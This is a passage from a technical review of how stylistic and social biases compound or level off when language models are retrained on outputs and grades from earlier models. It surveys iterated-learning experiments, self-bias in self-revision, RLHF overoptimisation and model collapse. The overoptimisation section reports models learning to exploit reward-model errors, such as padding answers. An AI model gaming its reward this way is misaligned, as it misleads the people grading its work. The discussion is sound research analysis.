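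Other retraining experiments also suggest that biases compound. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became more politically skewed with each training cycle, mostly toward the right. Three attempts to stop this failed, even when they prevented model collapse, which is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when models train on their own output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* extends the framework of Ren and colleagues to ten generations of fine-tuning.

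### Drift in text and estimates

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used the same kind of chain for a different purpose, to measure a model's prior expectations, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. If a chain converges to the prior regardless of its starting point, its final state shows those expectations. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 on each of several tasks. In one, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted his total lifespan. The next round's age was a random number between 1 and that prediction. The chains started from a lifespan of 150 years and settled after about two rounds. Chains about film lengths started from 800 minutes and took five rounds. The most common final answers matched those of people in earlier experiments.

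This is good evidence that a prior was at work. A predictor without one would choose a man's current age as the most likely value for his total lifespan, and its chain would shrink toward zero. The coin task is less convincing. GPT-4 estimated the chance of heads from ten coin flips, and its estimate was used to generate the next ten. Most chains ended near 0 or 100 percent, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as a prior for lopsided coins, like the one people have. But a model that only repeated the share of heads in each sample would produce much the same result, because random drift would take about two-thirds of such chains to all heads or all tails within 12 rounds.

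Zhu and Griffiths also treat GPT-4 as a sampler, whereas Ren and colleagues treat models as maximisers, which can exaggerate a bias. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits the task of estimating proportions to work out how to distinguish sampling from maximising.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how ordinary prose changes as it passes through a chain of models. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, 50 times in a row. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800, and measured how long, toxic, positive and difficult to read the texts became.

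To summarise a set of chains, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value

If s is 0, the starting text has no influence on the final one, and if s is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full. The strength of attraction is 1 − s, and the attractor is I/(1 − s), the level that the chains approach. Every combination of model, instruction and measure had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when the instruction left the most freedom, so the starting text lost its influence faster when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Attraction was weaker for length, and its direction depended on the model. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, but longer with Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o mini.

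Results after one pass were often a poor predictor of results after fifty. In one comparison, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. Developers who test only single answers could therefore miss a tendency that matters later. However, a chain changes more slowly as it approaches an attractor, so these results show biases accumulating only up to a limit. Because models changed length in different directions, the biases of unrelated models in a sequence might also partly cancel out.

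Results for newer and larger models are mixed. Perez and colleagues found weaker attraction in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B than in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, still found a clear preference in Llama 3 70B. In their game, pairs of players used an invented language to tell coloured shapes apart, and changed it as they played. The languages shaped by pairs of models were less varied than those shaped by human pairs, and gave more objects the same name. When a person played with a model, their language was closer to that of a human pair. Most of the models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so how strongly current ones drift is largely unknown.

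### When a model approves its own revisions

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added a judge, which the chains of text had lacked. A model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. Six models did this for ten rounds on translation, mathematics and a writing task with required words. The paper defined self-bias as the average gap between a model's score for its own work and the true score.

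The translation scale ran from −25, the worst score, to 0 for a perfect text. A graduate student rated samples of 50 translations from Yoruba, a West African language. Between the first draft and the tenth revision, GPT-4's overestimate rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations did not measurably improve.

In one example, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about diabetic mice, and both it and a human rater scored the result at −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", and made similar small changes elsewhere, but kept the central error. The final human score was again −11, while GPT-4 gave itself a perfect 0. Across the dataset, the revisions made the texts more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, but did not improve the quality that the task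 was about.

The models' weights never changed, so these numbers aren't evidence that their preferences became stronger. Selection alone can widen the gap. Xu and colleagues showed this in a second test, where a model wrote several translations and picked the one it scored highest. LLaMA 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and its pick from 32 by 20.9. Even a judge whose errors averaged zero would tend to overrate its pick, because an answer is more likely to get the highest score if the judge happens to overrate it. If 32 answers were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the winner's score would be about two standard deviations too high.

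This result still matters for the compounding view because a constant preference can do more damage as selection becomes more intense, and laboratories often train on the best of many attempts. However, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round with the largest LLaMA 2 model. When the feedback came from a separate system that could consult a correct translation, the bias was much lower and the translations improved.

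### A recent statement of the view

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write that biases "compound across generations". They describe a loop in which a biased model influences people's decisions, those decisions produce biased outcomes, and the outcomes return to the next model as text and feedback.

Their article is a commentary with no new experiments. As evidence for the first link, it cites a hiring study in which people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. As evidence that bias grows, it cites five studies and concludes that many biases have increased in later models. But successive models also differ in size, data and training methods, so an increase doesn't establish that the earlier model caused it. The commentary offers no experiment that follows a bias through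 the whole loop. It is mainly about race, gender and reasoning errors, and comes closest to style when it notes that models rate their own writing above equally good writing by others.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues call on developers to keep older models available and to release checkpoints from successive stages of training. Researchers could then find the stage at which a bias grows, which they can't do by comparing finished models.

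### Few chains train on grades

The main weakness of the case is that hardly any of this evidence comes from the loop in question, in which one model's grades train the next. The experiments with the light puzzle, acronyms, GPT-4's estimates, passed-along stories and self-revised translations all used prompts and left the models' weights fixed. Most of the studies that did retrain models reused text rather than grades. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) surveyed recent chains of language models in November and listed work on drifting text, cooperation, invented languages and models trained on their own output, but no chain of judges.

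The repeated DPO experiment comes closest, because the rankings changed the model's weights. But a separate model did the judging throughout, so the trained model never judged a successor. In the best-of-32 test, the model judged its own work, but the researchers didn't train anything on its choices.

The theory has a similar gap, because Ren and colleagues assume that each generation learns from examples passed on by the last. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly fit methods in which one model evaluates another's answers, and suggest treating the evaluations as part of the data. That may be reasonable, but a grade carries far less information than an example, and a model may not favor the same style when it grades as when it writes. A direct test would train a model on its predecessor's grades, use it to grade the next model, and compare that chain with one that keeps the same judge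 throughout.

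## The case that biases level off or are corrected

Developers usually collect new labels on what the latest model writes, keep much of their old data, and often use more than one judge. If a new model has picked up a habit that the labellers dislike, answers with that habit should start to lose comparisons in the next round. Even if nobody objects, the habit's growth has to slow eventually, because it can't appear in more than 100 percent of answers. A plot of the habit's frequency would flatten in either case, but correction by labellers would remove the bias, while reaching the limit would leave it in nearly every answer.

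### Overoptimisation over four rounds

A reward model learns from a limited number of labelled pairs, so it makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores tends to learn to exploit them. Suppose labellers preferred longer answers slightly more often in the first batch because those answers contained more facts. The reward model may then reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising although the labellers would like the answers less. Wolf and colleagues list length bias among the commonly reported forms of overoptimisation.

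To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know what the labellers really prefer, so Wolf and colleagues used their fixed 7-billion-parameter labeller as the reference. In each round it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from those labels and supplied the rewards. They then compared the reward model's scores with the labeller's on 2,000 other instructions.

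In the first round, the labeller's average score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 200). When the researchers restarted the language model in each round, it reached the same distance in later rounds without this collapse. The gap between the two sets of scores narrowed from round to round. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and every variant still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

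Collecting labels repeatedly probably helps because once a model has started to pad, the next batch of pairs contains padded answers that the labeller can reject. The new reward model learns from those rejections. Developers who collect labels only once don't get this information, because all their pairs come from the model before it learned to pad.

Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round the pool was four times the size of a single batch. When the researchers sampled from all rounds but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest batch alone. The advantage therefore probably came mostly from having more data and only partly from the variety of rounds.

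The results also depended on which language model each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model every round, and training it on the improved reward model, was the most robust choice, although it discarded whatever the last round had achieved. When the researchers instead continued from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the labeller never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its answers had lost variety, which limited what further training could do. Starting between the previous starting point and the latest model led to improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

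This fits the earlier list example, in which the habit compounded only if each generation continued from the last. But a company's successive models rarely start completely fresh, because they often train on older models' answers.

Four rounds can't show where the process ends. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem about repeated retraining that would guarantee a stable end point if its conditions held. At that point, developers who trained a language model on the reward model, collected new labels and retrained the reward model would get the same reward model again. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the language model's answers only a little. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, so the theorem can't guarantee that the process stabilizes.

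The experiment also tracked scores but didn't count how often any stylistic habit appeared. If the labeller favoured long answers, longer answers would have counted as an improvement. Repeated rounds brought the reward model's judgments closer to the labeller's, which corrects a bias only where the labeller is right.

### When both answers have the same habit

Labels on pairs carry less and less information about a habit as it spreads. Suppose a share p of a model's answers end with a summary, and a developer draws two answers at random. The chance that the first has a summary and the second doesn't is p(1−p), and the reverse has the same chance. The share of pairs that differ is therefore

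2p(1−p)

Only pairs in which one answer has a summary and the other doesn't can show directly whether a summary makes the judge more likely to choose an answer. When both answers have one or neither does, the choice depends on something else.

The table applies this to 1,000 pairs and a judge that prefers the answer with the summary six times out of ten when all else is equal, which again corresponds to a bonus of 0.41. The last column gives the typical statistical error when estimating that bonus from n differing pairs, which is 1/√(0.24 × n).

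| Answers with a summary | Pairs that differ | Wins and losses for the summary | Typical error of the estimated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 to 200 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 320 | 192 to 128 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 180 | 108 to 72 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 95 | 57 to 38 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 20 | 12 to 8 | 0.46 |

At 99 percent, the error is larger than the bonus. This is saturation, where the judge's labels are hardly distinguishable from those of a judge with no preference.

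Growth slows even if the reward model estimates the bonus exactly. In the earlier list example, the share reached 56 percent after four generations, and with the same multiplier it continues to 65, 74, 81, 86, 91 and 94. The increases shrink although the judge's preference hasn't changed. Anyone who measured only the last few generations might conclude that the bias was under control. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports similar slowing over repeated rounds of RLHF, as more of the new pairs had the feature in both answers. The gains in quality also slowed.

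Saturation can even make a bias harder to correct. Suppose developers bring in a new judge that penalizes summaries when 99 percent of answers already have them. Only about 20 of 1,000 pairs will contain one answer with a summary and one without, so the judge will have few chances to favor the answer without one. Reusing pairs from earlier rounds helps because they still contain both kinds of answer. Restarting from a model that hasn't acquired the habit also helps. Sampling more answers per prompt helps somewhat. When 90 percent of answers have summaries, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is 34 percent with four answers, compared with 18 percent with two.

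The formula applies to features that an answer either has or lacks. But two answers almost always differ in length, however long both are, so a judge can keep rewarding the longer one. Something else has to limit length, such as an explicit penalty or a labeller who gets tired of long answers.

### Keeping the old data

The other route for bias is training text that older models wrote. The main argument that this bias levels off comes from research on model collapse. Many early experiments replaced the training data in every generation with the latest model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) considered this unrealistic because text on the internet accumulates, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* they tested what happens when the old data stays.

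They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model started from scratch and trained either on the newest collection alone or on everything so far, including the original. With replacement, the error on unseen stories increased over the generations. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data wasn't the whole reason, since models that trained on equally large but purely synthetic collections still got worse, only more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the anchor in this experiment was outside the chain but wasn't human.)

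Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If data accumulates, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data in generation n, so its random noise shifts the model by 1/n as much, and squaring gives 1/n². After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

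This guarantee concerns random errors, which partly cancel out, whereas a stylistic bias pushes the same way each time. Suppose each model uses lists slightly more often than its training data does, by an amount b. When the pool contains n batches, the newest raises the pool's average by b/n, and the total increase is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That sum has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly. The data for the tenth model would have a bias of 1.9b and the data for the hundredth 4.2b, compared with 9b and 99b if each new batch replaced the old data. Keeping old data therefore greatly slows the growth of a consistent bias but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list the amplification of artifacts as a separate phenomenon from the one they studied.

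A supply of new human data does give a limit. In *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the latest model to a growing pool. If a model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ, the total amplification stays below

(m + k)/m × δ

To derive the limit, suppose the pool has an excess bias B. The model's labels then have a bias of at most B + δ, and the human labels have none, so the new batch averages at most k(B + δ)/(m + k). The pool's bias stops growing when this maximum equals B, which happens at B = kδ/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the formula. The total is at most 2δ if half of the new examples are human, and at most 10δ if one in ten is. The limit holds for any number of rounds, so this is probably the strongest formal argument that biases level off.

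The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A maximiser, which always gives the likelier label, calls everyone a nurse, while a sampler, which chooses labels in proportion to their probability, keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds. In their experiments with generated text, toxicity and repetition grew more when the model searched for the most probable continuation than when it sampled.

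The proof also assumes that the items to be labelled come from the same source in every round. This may be reasonable for photographs, but in preference training the latest model writes the answers that the judge compares, so the source changes whenever the model does.

Later papers disagree about how much protection mixed data offers. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that accumulating real data can mitigate collapse, but that even a small synthetic share can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites findings that error levelled off when models trained on samples from an accumulated pool, but also other researchers' findings that collapse persisted in mixtures of real and synthetic data. Much of the disagreement comes from differing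 definitions of collapse. Some include a model that stops improving, while others require its error to grow without limit.

Overall error can also hide a particular bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on human-written professional biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it generated. They measured how differently it recognised the occupations of men and women. In one version, where the model continued the openings of human-written biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The gap score reached 19.4 in the fifth round. Over the same rounds, the model became better at predicting its own training text, which developers might have taken as a good sign.

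Restarting each round from the same earlier model reduced the final gap to 17.9. But in another version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing a few examples, the gap ended at 18.9 with restarts and 13.5 without them. By then the model without restarts had dropped to about the level of guessing on the knowledge test, so its smaller gap isn't a success. These experiments concern gender rather than style. They also replaced the synthetic data in each round, so they don't contradict the case for keeping old data. They suggest that a restart alone is weaker protection when the training text still comes from the previous model.

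### Agreement among judges

Developers can also combine judges with different biases. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of an answer, plus a bias that all judges share, plus a bias of its own. If the individual biases are independent, averaging M judges shrinks their effect by a factor of √M, so ten judges reduce it to about a third, but the shared bias stays the same size.

In *UDA* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. The researchers converted each judge's choices into Elo ratings, which rank chess players using the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained a small network to adjust how much each comparison counted, partly according to how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own answer to the prompt. The network learned, without human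 labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

On 100 new prompts with human rankings, adjusting the judges' ratings raised their average correlation with the human ones from 0.65 to 0.81 and reduced the typical spread between judges from 194 rating points to 71. Before the adjustment, some judges overrated their own answers by up to 56 percent relative to the other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 21 percent. Afterwards, the range was 4 percent above to 15 percent below. Averaging the ten judges' unadjusted ratings gave a still higher correlation of 0.89, although a ranking of ten models is a small sample for comparing correlations.

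Greater agreement among judges doesn't necessarily make their judgments better. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". They also warn that if most judges prefer wordy answers, their method may reinforce that preference, which matters if model families share many of the same preferences. They used the adjusted judgments only to rank existing models and did not test whether a new model trained on them would acquire fewer habits.

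### A labeller that stays outside the chain

The best evidence for correction comes from set-ups with an outside anchor, meaning data or judgments from beyond the chain. Taori and Hashimoto's limit holds only if each round adds new human labels. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original stories in the training data. Most importantly, Wolf and colleagues used the same labeller in all four rounds, so their experiment shows what an outside anchor can do but doesn't test what happens when the labeller descends from the model it grades.

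Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed a process in which a model generates data, a fixed outside verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on what remains. They proved for linear regression that, with enough accepted data in later rounds, the model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", the verifier's own best estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the point the model converges to. If the verifier's estimate is correct, the model keeps improving. If it is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first and then stall or get worse, and if it is very wrong, the model can end up worse than it began.

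In one experiment, an image model first trained on just 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a verifier trained on 60,000 digits selected its output. It ended up performing almost as well as a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off early or got worse. The same researchers also tested a small language model that wrote news summaries. It improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds when they kept only the summaries that best matched reference versions, but made no real progress without that filter.

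For style, this means that a fixed labeller that slightly over-favours lists would bring the chain toward its preferred number of lists and hold it there, rather than letting the number grow without limit. But if each labeller is derived from the latest model, that preferred number can change, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the chain settles.

Actual training is likely to fall between these cases, because laboratories combine model judges with human annotations and checkable answers. These additions can correct only the habits they measure, and checking whether an answer is right, as in the light puzzle, does not measure its style. To keep the number of closing summaries steady, developers would need labels from people who care about summaries, and enough answers without summaries for those people to be able to choose them.

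## Whether a judge works like a learner or like a filter

In the fish-farm chains, each person removed about a third of the remaining distance between the current width and the chain's resting point, so the changes got smaller with every person. By contrast, a judge that gives closing summaries a bonus gives the same bonus whether 10 or 80 percent of answers already have one, and each round of training can multiply the odds of a summary again. Whether a bias stops growing therefore depends partly on whether a model judge affects the chain like a learner or like this kind of filter.

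Judging doesn't always act like a filter, though. Psychologists have built chains in which people do nothing but choose, and those chains settle.

### Chains of choices that settle

Sanborn and Griffiths (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, used the fish-farm story to study choices rather than memory. They trained participants similarly, with the same two average sizes but either a narrow or a wide spread around them. Participants then saw two fish at a time and picked the one they thought came from the farm. One was the chain's current fish and the other was a random variation on it. The chosen fish became the current fish for the next choice.

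The method takes its name from a family of computer techniques for sampling from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Suppose a person believes that a farm fish has size x with probability p(x), and chooses between two fish in proportion to these probabilities. The chance of moving from the current size x to a proposed size x* is then

p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

Now imagine many such chains, with the share of chains at each size already equal to p. The flow of chains from x to x* is proportional to

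p(x) × p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

Swapping x and x* leaves this expression unchanged. So if the experimenter proposes a step from x to x* as often as the reverse, equal numbers of chains move in each direction and the shares stay at p. As in the convergence theorem for learners, the chains approach this distribution, which represents what the chooser believes about farm fish, from any starting point.

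The results from 40 participants fit the theory fairly well. Each participant's three chains started from widely separated sizes and usually met after about 20 choices. After that, their averages matched the training averages well, although their spreads tended to be too wide. Sanborn and Griffiths excluded eight other people because their chains never crossed, so the experiment is better evidence about where chains settle than about how reliably they settle. In a further demonstration, a participant chose between stick figures of animals. The chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs all began from the same three figures but ended in different places.

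Some people pick the likelier fish nearly always, which is more often than the formula assumes. Sanborn and Griffiths model this by raising each probability to a power γ (gamma). The chain then settles on a distribution proportional to p(x)^γ, which has the same peak as p but is narrower when γ is above 1.

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) put GPT-4 in the participant's place. It chose which of two colours, written as numbers, better matched one of six objects, including a strawberry and a lemon. The chains settled slowly, and for five of the six objects they came closer to the colours people have in mind than GPT-4 did when asked for a colour directly. The match was still poor, with distances between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

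### Where the candidates come from

Suppose a judge prefers an answer with a closing summary over one without six times out of ten. If each winner next faces an answer of the opposite kind, the share of winners with summaries reaches 60 percent and stays there. If developers instead train a model on the judge's choices, use that model to write the next candidates, and repeat the process, the share passes 60 percent and keeps rising.

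The judge is the same in Sanborn and Griffiths's study and in repeated training, but the candidates come from different sources. Sanborn and Griffiths generated them by a procedure that ignored how common each size had become. In repeated training, the current model writes the candidates, so a feature that wins one round appears in more of the next round's candidates.

A third arrangement makes the point clearer. Suppose the original model writes every challenger, however long the chain runs. Balancing the flows as before shows that the chain settles where the share of each answer y is proportional to

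old(y) × exp(R(y))

This is the formula for a single round of training with β = 1. The chain therefore ends with the same result as one round of training, no matter how many choices the judge makes among the original model's answers.

When each round starts from the latest model, the effects multiply. One round multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor, and after T rounds

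new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(T × r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states this result for repeated training on a fixed reward. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that T ideal rounds at a given β equal one round at β/T. Ten cautious rounds therefore end in the same place as one round with a tenth of the penalty for change. A developer who only checked that each model stayed close to its predecessor would miss this.

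Applying the same reward T times has the same effect as applying it once with γ equal to T. A judge who chooses mildly but acts on the chain 20 times can therefore have as much effect as one who acts once but chooses very decisively, like the decisive choosers in the fish experiment.

The multiplication depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares two versions of repeated training. If developers measure change from the original model in every round, the search stays close to that model. If they measure it from the previous round's model, each step is small but the total can grow. A company that continues training from its latest weights could therefore avoid accumulation, at least in the ideal case, by keeping the original model as its reference.

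### One habit under four rules

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers end with a summary. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share with a summary divided by the share without, here ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Let each round of judging add 0.4, which is almost exactly the six-in-ten preference with β at 1. After T rounds the share is

1 / (1 + exp(2.20 − 0.4 × T))

The table compares this rule with three others. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the corresponding figures for a real series of models.

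| Rule | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model continues from the last | 45% | 86% | Nearly all answers |
| Each model restarts from the original | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Each model continues, but 30% of the training data is human text with the original rate | 22% | 28% | 31% |
| Each model continues, and the judge's preference grows with the habit | 69% | Over 99% | Nearly all answers |

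In the first row, growth slows toward the end only because of saturation.

Human text creates a true equilibrium. When 31 percent of the latest model's answers have a summary, the judge's selection raises the share to 41 percent. Mixing in 30 percent human text, where the share is still 10 percent, brings the total back to 31 percent. Human text lowers the share more when the habit is more common, as a prior does in a chain of learners.

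The level at which the habit settles depends heavily on how much of the mixture is human text. It settles at 73 percent of answers with 10 percent human text and at 16 percent with 50 percent human text. A tic that human writers never use would settle at 9 percent of answers with 30 percent human text, and would disappear if human text made up more than a third of the mixture.

In the last row, each judge adds 0.4 plus 0.2 times the total shift in log-odds so far. The first judge adds 0.4, the next 0.48, then 0.58, 0.69 and 0.83. The habit reaches 86 percent in about six rounds instead of ten. This is the worst case for a laboratory in which every model judges its successor, and it occurs only if a model's preference for the habit grows as the habit becomes more common in its own writing.

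Restarting every model from the original limits the habit even when the judge picks it up and rewards it a little more. The share settles at 15 percent, compared with 14 percent under a constant judge. This protection would fail if the judge's bonus for the habit grew by more than one unit for every unit of shift in the judge's own writing. Mixing in 30 percent human text also keeps the habit from taking over, but the share settles at about 56 percent with the changing judge, far above the 31 percent with a constant one.

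### Training on the winners

The multiplication rule doesn't require reinforcement learning. In many image generators, users see several pictures for each prompt and enlarge one, and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if the next model only imitates the chosen pictures. It assumes that the user picks one of K candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), and that the new model is trained without the rewards or the rejected pictures.

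With a very large number of candidates, this multiplies each picture's probability by exp(r), up to a constant. T rounds of imitation are then equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = 1/T. With fewer candidates, each step is smaller. If the judge in the summary example picks the better of only two answers, the share rises from 10 percent to 22 percent after five rounds and 42 percent after ten. The share grows at roughly half the speed, but it still doesn't level off below 100 percent.

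Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model's output converges to the highest-reward answers among those the original model could produce. Before then, the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), so progress slows as the answers become alike. The highest-reward answers keep their original proportions relative to one another. For example, if a judge scores summaries highly but gives the same score whether they begin with "Overall" or "In short", selection alone will leave the ratio between the two phrases unchanged.

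Adding real data in every round limits how far the model can move from that data, though the average reward still ends up higher than at the start. The proof requires the selected data to be less than 1/(K − 1) times the real data, where K is the number of candidates. With two candidates, more than half of the training set must therefore be real. The example with 30 percent human text doesn't meet this condition, but it still settles because a feature that starts at 10 percent can become at most ten times as common.

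Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generated small pictures from ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 winners and retrained the model on them. When the reward was an image classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds.

Their other reward is a closer parallel to stylistic bias. It was higher for pictures that the classifier could confidently assign to a class, whichever class it was. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became more and more unequal. A judge that rewards clear answers could promote bulleted lists in the same way if it scores lists as slightly clearer. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the proportions stayed roughly even while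 the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Adding another judge doesn't necessarily stop the loss of variety. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner selects the training data and the public then selects which outputs continue to circulate. If the owner and the public share some favourites, only those survive in the long run. If their favourites are identical, variety disappears faster. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them.

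The owner seems to have an advantage because the set-up has the model reproduce the owner's selection directly. If both selections multiplied the odds, their rewards would add up and the order wouldn't matter. A second judge that penalized summaries by 0.4 would then cancel the first judge's preference, while one that neither rewarded nor penalized summaries would leave their growth unchanged.

### Judges with a target

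Selection can also bring a model to a stable point. Yi and colleagues prove that retraining leads to the verifier's own best estimate when the verifier accepts only items close enough to its prediction. Such a verifier rejects more items when the model's estimate is either too high or too low, so the filter pushes the model toward one value from both sides.

Length is a good example. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and follow a bell curve. The judge's ideal is 300 words, and its reward for an answer of another length is

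−(length − 300)² / (2 × 100²)

Applying the multiplication rule T times, with β at 1, gives an average length of

(800 + 300 × T) / (4 + T)

The average length is 220 words after one round, 250 after four and 280 after sixteen. Each round adds fewer words as the average approaches 300, as happens in a chain of learners.

Even with a target, the filter differs from a learner because it removes variety. The standard deviation of the lengths falls from 50 words to 35 after four rounds and 22 after sixteen, and it continues toward zero as the lengths converge on the judge's favourite. By contrast, chains of people who sample from their beliefs keep the whole spread of what they expect, including the two clusters of fish widths.

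It is also hard to set a target for features that an answer either has or lacks. People may find closing summaries tiresome mainly because so many answers have them, but a judge that reads one answer at a time can't see how many others end the same way. It can reward or penalise a summary, and repeated training will push the share of answers with one toward 100 percent or zero. To hold the share at 20 percent, for example, the judge would have to compare whole collections of answers, or developers would have to adjust the reward as the share changed.

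### When the preference follows the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, dropped the assumption that the judge stays the same. In their model, users select outputs for the next round of training, and the users' preferences then shift slightly toward the new model's typical output. The users are human, but the mathematics would also apply to a model judge whose preferences follow its predecessors' output.

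If all the training data comes from the users' selections, any kind of output can permanently take over. When one kind has a large enough early advantage in both the model's output and the users' preferences, that advantage reinforces itself until only that kind remains. If the training data includes enough outside reference data, successive model generations instead settle into the same state wherever they start.

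In an experiment with the same ten classes of pictures, when users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes grew from about 10 to more than 95 percent of the output in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When 90 percent of the pictures in every round were real, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

This is weaker evidence about changing judges than it may seem, because preferences moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, the starting preference still had 82 percent of the weight, so a fixed preference would have produced much the same takeover. Wei and colleagues report that faster adaptation changed how quickly preferences shifted but not the general pattern.

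The guarantee of a single resting point is also very conservative. By the formula in Wei and colleagues' theorem, it would cover the picture experiment only if selected synthetic data made up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set. Even for a judge whose preferences never exceed 0.4, the limit is about 8 percent. The summary example settles with 70 percent synthetic data, so the theorem probably understates how much a chain can contain and still settle. Wei and colleagues note that their constants describe the worst case.

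They also found that the choice of reference data matters as much as its amount. They wanted each of four classes, out of ten, to keep at least 8 percent of the output. All four fell short when the reference was an even mixture of classes and supplied half of the training data. All four stayed above 8 percent when the reference was weighted toward them, although only a third of the data was real. For style, this suggests that developers could choose human text in which the habit they want to limit is rare.

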